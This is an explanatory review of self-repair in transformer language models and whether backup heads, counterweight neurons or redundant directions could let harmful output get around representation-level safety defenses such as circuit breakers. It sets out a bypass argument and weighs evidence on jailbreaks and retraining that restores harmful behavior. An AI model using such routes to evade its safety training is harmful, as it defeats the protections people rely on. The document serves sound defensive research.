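# Self-repair and redundant pathways as routes around representation-level safety defenses

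## The question and the parts of a model it concerns

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained language model to compensate for part of what it loses when someone disables one of its parts. It was a nuisance to researchers, who would switch off a part that seemed to do some job and find that the model still did much of that job. Self-repair matters for AI safety because some safety training removes, scrambles or redirects the internal pattern that accompanies harmful output, in the hope that the model cannot produce the output without it. But if a model can compensate for the loss of a part, it might also compensate for the loss of that pattern, and a user with the right prompt could still get the harmful answer.

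Whether this worry is well founded depends on how language models compute, and on what exactly an experimenter takes out when "removing" something.

### A running sum

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

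No part overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, still describe current models in these terms. A component, in what follows, is any part that writes to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP or a single neuron. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one layer as

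$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m^{l}$ is what its MLP adds.

At the top of the stack, a fixed matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and higher scores become higher probabilities of coming next. Since the final vector is a sum and the matrix acts linearly, the score is a sum too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this to split the score of the correct next token into one term per component:

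$$\text{score} = \sum_i w \cdot C_i + b$$

Here $C_i$ is the output of component $i$, $w$ holds the weights for the token in question, and $b$ is a constant. Just before the readout, the model rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so $w$ depends a little on everything in the stream. Removing one component can therefore change the terms of all the others, even if their outputs stay the same.

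A direction is a line in the space where these vectors live. A single neuron always writes along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the input. The more interesting directions seem to represent a property of the text, such as "this request is harmful". Researchers look for them by running a model on contrasting inputs and finding the line along which its states differ. This method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis (some properties are directions) from a strong form (all are). They find much better support for the weak form, and cite a network trained on a board game whose representation of the board was highly non-linear. A defense that edits a direction could therefore leave in place any part of a property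 that doesn't lie along a line.

### Taking something out

Ablation means replacing a component's output, or removing a direction, while the model runs, to see what changes. There are four common kinds:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output the same component gave on some other text.
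- Directional ablation leaves the components alone and subtracts from the state $x$ whatever lies along a direction $v$, giving $x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{|v|^2}\,v$. Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

Zero, mean and resample ablation are not interchangeable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for a component. If a head always adds roughly the same vector and later layers depend on it, zeroing the head can ruin the output for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean and resample ablation are less disruptive because, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. A model that still works after mean ablation of a head has therefore lost only the head's information about how this text differs from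 the others in the set, and it keeps the head's constant contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the problem measurable by pairing true statements with matching false ones and placing every intervention on a neuron on a single scale. At +1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between them and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Zero and mean ablation set the neuron to a point on this scale that varies from prompt to prompt and that the experimenter does not choose. Two experimenters who report removing the same neuron may therefore have removed quite different amounts of signal. If little was removed, the model's continued performance is weak evidence of redundancy.

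McGrath and colleagues measure the result of altering a component using two definitions from the study of causality. The total effect is the change in the score when all later components can respond to the alteration. The direct effect is the change in the score when every other component is held at its original output, so that only the altered component's own term in the sum changes.

Suppose that only two components matter for the score of the right next word: a head A and a later component B, which reads the stream after A has written to it. Normally A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.2, for a score of 0.7. Now zero-ablate A. With B held at 0.2 the score falls to 0.2, so the direct effect of the ablation is −0.5. The total effect depends on B:

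| B's response to the loss of A | B now adds | Score | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Makes up part of the loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fails, because it needed A | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The middle row shows self-repair, measured as the gap between the two effects, which is 0.3 here. Rushing and Nanda use the same figures in an illustration. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They had expected the result in the bottom row, which seems more likely beforehand because removing a part should remove its own contribution and might also disrupt later parts.

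However, a small total effect doesn't prove that a model has a backup component. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is computed after $x$. If $f$ supplies whatever $x$ fails to supply, knocking out $x$ changes nothing because $f$ replaces it. Knocking out $x$ also changes nothing if $f = -x$, but in that case $f$ always cancels $x$, so $x$ never had any influence on the output.

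### What the defenses try to do

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for the text it produces, typically for refusing. A representation-level defense trains the model's internal states directly. The best-known version is representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model until its states on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. They expected this to cover attacks absent from training because, on their account, a model uses the same representation to write harmful text whichever attack elicits it, so a defender who breaks that representation needn't anticipate the prompts. Representation Noising, a related but more ambitious method, is meant to eliminate the information useful for harmful tasks from the intermediate states, so that even someone who holds the model's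 weights would struggle to train the ability back, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

### The bypass argument

The case against these defenses denies that harmful output has to use the representation they change. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Models keep producing an output after someone removes the part that carried it.
2. This holds for harmful output too, and the computation that takes over avoids the representation the defense has changed.
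3. Some input, or some small edit to the model's states or weights, activates that computation.
4. An optimizer, meaning a program that searches automatically over prompts, states or weights, can find that input or edit.

The later sections test these premises in turn. They differ a good deal in how much support they start with.

Backup components matter little in the intact model but much more once other components have been removed. In a famous example, the small language model GPT-2 is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. It completes the sentence with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.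 Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to a logical OR because either part is enough, so disabling them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

That result gives little support to the second premise, because completing a sentence with the right name is a narrow task in a small, old model, and writing usable instructions for malware involves much more. Some evidence also counts against the premise. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, choosing those that most supported harmful answers and mattered little for ordinary tasks. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under jailbreaks (prompts or manipulations that get around a model's refusals). Zeroing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech. If models had many ready substitutes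 for producing harmful text, removing so few weights shouldn't have such a large effect.

But Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary, not that they make up the whole mechanism. A little further training on harmful examples largely restored the behavior. That training may have activated a dormant substitute or rebuilt what was missing, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

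The experiments behind the first premise also differ from the situation in the second. An ablation is applied to a finished model whose weights then stay fixed, whereas a defense changes the weights over many steps until the internal states satisfy its objective. If a component in a lower layer restores the old pattern higher up early in this training, the penalty stays high and training goes on to weaken that component too. Training has therefore already worked against compensation that happens before the point where the defense measures the states, at least on the texts it used, but not against compensation in later layers or on other texts.

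The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. A model's weights can contain a computation that no prompt triggers, in which case only attackers with access to the model's internals could exploit it. Even if some prompt does trigger the computation, such prompts may be so rare that no feasible search would find one.

### What "another route" can mean

The claim that a model "found another route" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

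A redundant pathway may be another component, as with GPT-2's backup heads. This is the best-documented kind, but the weakest as a way around a representation-level defense. Such a defense defines its objective on the model's state, which is a sum that doesn't record which component wrote what. A backup head can compensate for the loss of another head, but if it writes the same content along the same direction, it reproduces exactly the pattern the defense was trained to prevent.

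A redundant pathway may be another direction in the same layer. A model could encode the same fact about a request along two directions, so that later layers could still read one after the other was changed. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream at each position holds 2,560 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 2,559 dimensions untouched. Only an experiment can show whether any of those dimensions carries information that could produce harmful text.

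A route around a defense may also be an input that the defense doesn't cover. A defense changes a model's states on the texts used to train the defense and on texts that resemble them closely enough. If the same request is written in a cipher or an uncommon language, the model's original computation might run unchanged, which requires neither self-repair nor redundancy. A successful jailbreak of a defended model is therefore weak evidence for self-repair, since the simpler explanation is that the defense didn't cover that input.

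These can occur together. An unusual prompt might lead a different head to write along a different direction.

### Why a route cannot skip a layer

In a plain transformer, no path bypasses the defended layer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove that the model's next-token probabilities are a fixed function of the residual stream at any single layer, taken across all token positions. Each layer computes its output from the stream below it and fixed weights, so once the stream at layer 10 is given, nothing earlier can make a further difference. They also tested this by overwriting the stream of a model working on one text with the stream from another text, at every layer, and the output probabilities exactly matched those of the other text.

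The phrase "all positions" matters because later attention heads can read information from any earlier token. A defense that alters the state only at the last token leaves the states at earlier tokens available to those heads.

Information can also pass a layer without using any of its components. The residual stream is a sum, and as Elhage and colleagues note, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Something written at layer 3 can reach layer 30 without any head or neuron in between acting on it. It is still present in the stream at every layer on the way, where a probe or a training objective could in principle pick it up. The full set of states at one layer is thus a complete cut, meaning that everything the input contributes to the output must pass through it. A bypass of a defense placed there must also go through those states, either along directions the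 defense left alone or on inputs where its change has no effect.

Some newer models, such as the one described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), widen the plain transformer's single residual stream into several parallel streams that mix from layer to layer. The argument should still hold if one counts all the streams together. However, most existing tools for looking inside models assume a single stream and, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), do not carry over directly.

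Attention Residuals, described in *Depth Memory* (2026), are a bigger departure. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers instead of a single running sum. The weights are learned, and a layer can give nearly all the weight to a very early output. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a coarser version that keeps one sum for every four transformer blocks. In such a model, a late layer could read an early output and largely bypass the changes a defense made in between, so the complete cut would have to include every stored output, not just the input to one layer. The experiments on ablation, pruning and rerouting described above all used models with a single running sum.

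## What self-repair is and how much of a lost effect it restores

Rushing and Nanda turn the gap between total and direct effect into a formula. They ablate an attention head, let everything after it respond, and compute

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. With the figures from the earlier example, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or three fifths of what the head contributed.

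The example treats the head's direct effect as falling to zero. That's roughly right for resample ablation, since a head's output on an unrelated text rarely favors the correct word in this one. When removing a useful head causes a loss larger than its direct effect, the formula gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda count as damage to later components rather than repair.

The formula measures the size of a gap but doesn't identify its cause. The same 0.3 could come from a spare head that takes over the lost work or from a component that stopped lowering the score. The bypass argument needs a substitute, and only the spare head resembles one.

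### How much comes back

Researchers first came across the effect by accident, while tracing how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, handles sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). They measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's, a lead that averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Three late heads, called "name movers", attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The team mean-ablated all three, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names so as to remove only the information about which name was correct. To their surprise, the lead fell by only 5%.

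A second search after the ablation found new heads that write the name directly, and the eight strongest were called backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names about equally, and the last two tended to copy the wrong one.

McGrath and colleagues tested more than one kind of sentence, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, substituting outputs from 15 other prompts, and added up how much the direct effects of all later layers changed. Around the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the score lost to the ablation. In the cases they examined closely, a single later attention layer grew in importance while the other attention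 layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, but noted that the repair is incomplete because the model's score still drops on average.

McGrath and colleagues also found that compensation explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. This means that the later layers' response tracked the size of the loss closely enough from prompt to prompt for a straight line to fit the data well. It doesn't mean that 92% of the loss was restored. The amount restored depends on the line's slope, which was below one at every layer past the 13th.

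Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of whole layers, and general text instead of facts. They used a million tokens of The Pile, the mixed text collection on which their main model, Pythia-1B, was trained, and repeated the test on other models up to Llama-7B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so the model predicted better without the head. For some heads with a sizable direct effect, they found no clear relation between that effect and the drop in the score. They concluded that no simple rule, such as "late heads are repaired by 70%", would fit the data.

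### Where the repair comes from

Some repair happens without any component changing what it does. Rushing and Nanda saw it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or neuron exists that could respond. The cause is the rescaling just before the readout. The model divides the final vector by a factor $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the vector. The factor drops to a smaller $S'$, and the model divides everything that is left by a smaller number. If nothing else responds, the score changes by

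$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term increases the score the token already had, and the second is the loss of the head's direct effect, slightly magnified. If the token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore restores 0.19 of the 0.5 lost.

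Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They present this only as a rough indication. They used the 2% of tokens on which each head mattered most, and they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because some uncapped shares were extreme. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their own experiments to rescaling. The estimates may differ partly because Ahmad and colleagues measure the gap between two answers, whereas Rushing and Nanda measure the score of one token, and scaling up by 2% adds less to a small gap than to a large score. Rescaling amplifies what the remaining components write but can't restore something the model has stopped computing, so it doesn't support the bypass argument.

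Other repair comes from counterweights, which are components that already oppose another component in the intact model. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to the right word's score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts $0.7x$, so that together they add $0.3x$. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$ even though the head's direct effect was $x$. The formula counts this as $0.7x$ of self-repair, although no other component has started doing what the head did.

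Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had already seen it in whole MLP layers. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from MLPs that reduced their suppression. Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron restored 10% of one late head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons help depends on the prompt. For a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out.

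Attention heads can be counterweights too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one late head in GPT-2 small does across ordinary web text:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they tend to predict "love".
2. The head detects that prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more room for "war".

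They attribute 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism. In the sentence about Mary and John, the head lowers the score of the right answer, "Mary", because that name has already appeared and the name movers predict it. Without the name movers, the head has little to suppress, so the score recovers somewhat. This head and a similar one account for 39% of the self-repair by attention heads in that task.

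Backup name movers are the one clear case here of a component taking over another's function. According to McDougall and colleagues, these heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. It is still unclear what signal they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction encoding the predicted name from the heads' input, most backup heads behaved much as before, so the signal must lie at least partly elsewhere. Researchers also disagree about whether such heads switch on after an ablation or were already active.

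### Larger models seem to repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these contributions exactly, again on sentences with two names. They write the harm that reaches the output as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is the suppression that copy-suppressing heads release, $B$ is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling. When they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, total repair came to 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from $B$ and 0.32 from $R$, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. So roughly half of the repair came from something other than a released brake or a change of scale, though $B$ lumps together every remaining component and some of those may be counterweights as well.

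They then compared six Pythia models that had seen the same data in the same order. After a removal worth 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters made up the whole loss and a little more. The 12-billion model let 0.38 through, so it restored only about a quarter. In a further test they held the responding heads at their normal outputs so that they could not react:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Harm when all parts respond | Harm with backup heads held | Harm with backup and copy-suppressing heads held |
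|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Negative harm means that the right name's lead grew. Most of the 410M model's resilience came from copy suppression, which normally subtracts about 1.1 logits from that lead. In the 12B model it subtracts only 0.2, so there is much less suppression to lift. The 12B model's backup heads still help, since holding them fixed adds about 0.30 logits of harm, but the attention heads' responses sum to just 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in different heads may partly cancel, though they haven't tested this. The response is also more spread out in the larger model. One head supplies at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, while the 12B model needs 34 heads to reach that share.

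By the same accounting, the 6.9B Pythia model restored about a third of what it lost, far below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured in a model of similar size. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ and one experiment removed selected heads while the other removed a whole layer. Still, the gap makes it hard to give a single percentage for how much models repair.

If repair kept shrinking with model size, the first premise of the bypass argument would be weaker for today's leading models than the GPT-2 results suggest. Gupta and colleagues also saw the trend in a second model family, OPT. However, 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and all their prompts come from 30 sentence templates.

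### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their Chinchilla model repaired itself despite being trained without dropout.

Nobody ablates a model in normal use, so it's unclear why models would develop the ability to survive ablation, which looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that training supplies its own dropout, because if an update occasionally breaks a component, a model that tolerates the breakage will do better. It's also possible that much of self-repair has no purpose. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves in some deliberate sense, but grew more doubtful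 when part of the effect turned out to be a mathematical side effect of rescaling.

Their preferred explanation, which they call speculative, is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first capable head copies the name and clears the signal. If that head is ablated, the signal remains in the stream until it reaches a later head that can also copy the name. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, counts self-repair as support for the hypothesis. Using the hypothesis to explain self-repair as well would be circular, so independent evidence matters more.

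Some evidence fits the idea that layers refine a draft. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. They also fed a head in GPT-2 Medium its own output, and the more they added, the less of it the head wrote. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that running a block of layers repeatedly in an already trained model gives modest but consistent gains in accuracy.

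Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. They report anecdotally that induction heads seem not to be self-repaired. These heads continue repeated patterns, so if A was followed by B earlier, they predict B when A comes up again. Also, some circuits consist of several steps that depend on each other, which a model can't easily repeat at every layer.

Other work seems to contradict the remark about induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer that still reached about 98% accuracy without its strongest induction head, because the weaker ones together were enough. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only part of the benefit that each model tested drew from repetition, ranging from 3.6% to 63.7%.

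But a model can keep its ability without repairing anything. Suppose ten heads each add a little to the right answer's score. If one is removed and the other nine add exactly what they did before, the score falls by the full direct effect of the missing head. Self-repair is then zero, though the answer may still be correct. The formula can't detect this redundancy, but a defender would have to worry about it just as much, since the remaining heads could also sustain harmful output.

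Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, attribute self-repair to the training data. Separate passages of a text often reveal the same hidden fact, such as its topic. A model that learns to read each clue separately may develop several units that estimate the same fact. To test this, they trained small transformers on two artificial languages with matching surface statistics, only one of which had a hidden variable governing the whole sequence. Compensation between attention heads appeared with that language but stayed near zero with the other. For whole layers, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

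Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a model will stay misaligned unless an alignment method replaces every way the model can implement a harmful capability. Their experiments don't establish this, because none of them involves a harmful capability or a defense. Their theorem also predicts too much repair. It implies that removing one of the redundant units leaves the correct token's score, on average, at least as high as before, but McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both found that the score usually falls.

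### Recovery from damaged inputs

Models can also compensate for damaged input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The main model, which had never been trained on corrupted sequences, still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also often answered correctly when words were missing, replaced or misspelled.

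To see where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck copied internal states from the clean run into the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the small model's first layer, copying had about 20 times more effect at corrupted positions than at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Ablating all eight heads in one layer still left accuracy close to normal on average.

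Garg and Beck call this a "related but distinct" problem, and the difference matters for defenses. Ablation removes part of the model but leaves the input intact. Here the whole model is present, and the redundancy is in the text, where a few surviving numbers are enough to determine the rule. This kind of recovery therefore provides little evidence about spare components.

Recovery from garbled text might still matter for jailbreaks, because a model that understands a garbled request could answer it. Whether a defense would catch the request depends on the states the model ends up in. In the small model, successful recovery brought the final-position state close to the clean one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. In failed cases, the similarity was about 0.40. If harmful requests behaved the same way, a garbled request that the model understood would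 produce much the same state as the plain request, which is the state the defense had changed. In the large models, similarity to the clean state often failed to separate success from failure.

### One token at a time

Most of the ablation results measure the score of a single next token, and the tasks are harmless ones, such as predicting a name, a fact or the next word of a web page. Harmful answers can run to hundreds of tokens, and none of these studies tested whether partial repair at each step would be enough to produce usable instructions.

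The measure also leaves out much of what components do, because it counts only what a head writes directly toward the answer, and many heads instead prepare information for later parts of the model. Rushing and Nanda regard this as a strong limitation of their work. In the early layers of the model McGrath and colleagues studied, for example, ablations had large total effects but almost no direct effects, so there was little direct contribution to restore even though the damage reached the output.

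McGrath and colleagues left open whether a model restores lost internal features or only the final score. This is a serious gap in the bypass argument, because a representation-level defense changes features that later layers use. A model could regain its score for "Mary" through rescaling and reduced suppression without recovering any of the lost features.

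## Whether backup components switch on or were already acting

A backup head might stay inactive until the heads it backs up fail. Or it might respond to those heads all the time, so that removing them changes its input and, in proportion, its output. Gong and colleagues based a search method on the first possibility, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that the second explains the results of ablation studies.

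The difference matters to anyone who wants to list a model's spare routes before an attacker finds them. A backup component that has no effect in the intact model is hard to find there. If a backup is already responding, they could measure its response in advance, or perhaps even read it from the weights.

### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

The method of Gong and colleagues, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of components whose job is already clear, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small. It then takes every other component $u$ in turn:

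1. Ablate $u$ alone and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate $S$, then ablate $S$ and $u$ together, and measure how much the loss of $u$ changes the output this time.
3. Subtract the first change from the second.

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

$z_M$ is the model's logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A component that matters equally in both conditions has zero growth, however important it is.

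It might seem simpler to look for backups in the intact model. Gong and colleagues use a toy model to prove that this can fail. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary components are present and 0 once they are gone, and let $a$ be the activity of a backup. The score is

$$\text{score} = \left[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\right] w$$

When $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a$ is, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. A component with no connection to the output would give the same results, so any method that tests one component at a time in the intact model must rate the two the same. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a$ and the backup supplies the whole score.

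The backup in this proof has activity 1 throughout, but the later computation does not use it while $q = 1$. "Dormant" describes a component's effect on the output, so a dormant backup may or may not have to switch on.

Gong and colleagues test whether each method ranks GPT-2 small's eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They grade the rankings by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best of four standard scores computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring each head's importance after the removal, without subtracting its earlier importance, gave 0.758. However, only four of the top eight heads in the conditional co-ablation ranking are documented backups.

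Any damage of similar size might expose the same heads. To test this, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of the output change. Removing those sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the normalization at its values from the intact model. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, but the method still scored 0.909 when compared only against heads in those layers.

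A high rank doesn't prove that a head repairs anything. So they removed the name movers and held the documented backups at their original outputs, which prevented the backups from responding. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by a further 0.57. Removing only the backups reduced the lead by 0.30 and removing only the name movers reduced it by 0.28, but removing all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30.

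They also tested whether the recovered heads fill a gap in the known circuit, the set of heads that researchers credit with the task. If the circuit is complete, running it with everything else mean-ablated should reproduce the full model's response to losing the name movers. The difference between the two responses is the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. However, adding the top eight heads ranked only by importance after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although just one of those eight is a documented backup. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones.

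Evidence from other models is thinner, because nobody has documented their backups. On eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by their method. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads. But choosing the ten by the intact-model score that did best in the GPT-2 test worked about as well on average (6.9 times the random damage, against 6.7), so their method's clear advantage in GPT-2 didn't carry over. Across four kinds of removed heads in GPT-2, growth only weakly predicted how much repair a head performed, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

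### A straight line instead of a switch

An ordinary ablation compares a model with a component and a model without it. Two points can't show whether a backup switched on at some threshold or rose steadily. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary how much of the signal they take away, using their scale from +1 (normal value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (value on the opposite statement). If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the opposite value minus the normal one, setting the component to $v$ gives a dose of

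$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Zero ablation therefore has a dose of $2m/\Delta$. The dose for mean ablation averages close to 0 on a balanced set of statements, but it reached 5.1 for pairs with little contrast. Resample ablation from a balanced set has roughly equal chances of leaving the signal unchanged and reversing it.

Their main task asks four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They set the core to a chosen dose and measure what a later direction contributes under that dose. To do so, they replace the direction's activation with the value it takes on the opposite statement and record how far the correct verdict's lead falls. The contributions follow an approximate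 rule, which they call an affine law:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \text{dose}$$

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The gain is how much the contribution changes per unit of the core's signal. With a positive gain the direction is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and contributes less when that signal disappears. With a negative gain they call it a counterweight. Three neurons from the Mistral model show how this works, with contributions calculated from their fitted lines and averaged over true and false statements:

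| Neuron | Own | Gain | Intact model (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Layer 24, no. 5072 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Neuron 8773 pushes against the correct verdict in the intact model. Removing the core's signal cuts this effect by about half. An ablation study would count the reduction as 0.40 of repair, even though the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict. Neuron 5072 is a relay.

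Neuron 4907 is the most instructive of the three. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model because its own term and its gain nearly cancel, and it supports the correct verdict once the core's signal is gone. The same line describes it before and after, even though the change looks just like a dormant backup switching on. It also shows that "counterweight" is a loose name, since Ahmad and colleagues apply it to any direction with a negative gain, including some that never oppose the correct answer.

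Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in new measurements at +½ and −½, depending on the model.

This counts against a sharp, shared threshold, but it doesn't show that the relationship is linear. Straight lines between neighboring old measurements predicted the results at the new, intermediate doses better than the single fitted line did, so the relationship curves somewhat. Each point is also an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements, so a neuron that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, could still produce a nearly straight line of averages.

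The gains also have some basis in the fixed weights. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the core's write direction matches the directions that each later component reads. Ranking components by this match gave a similar order to ranking them by the size of their gain, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't indicate the sign of the gain, so it can't be used to distinguish relays from counterweights. It also correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model as with the gain.

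It is unclear how far the law extends. The directions were selected because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the 52-to-16 split is weak evidence about components in general. The main task also measures only a single answer token. The linear relationship holds only within the range of activations that occur naturally, and most responses leveled off when the core was pushed past full reversal.

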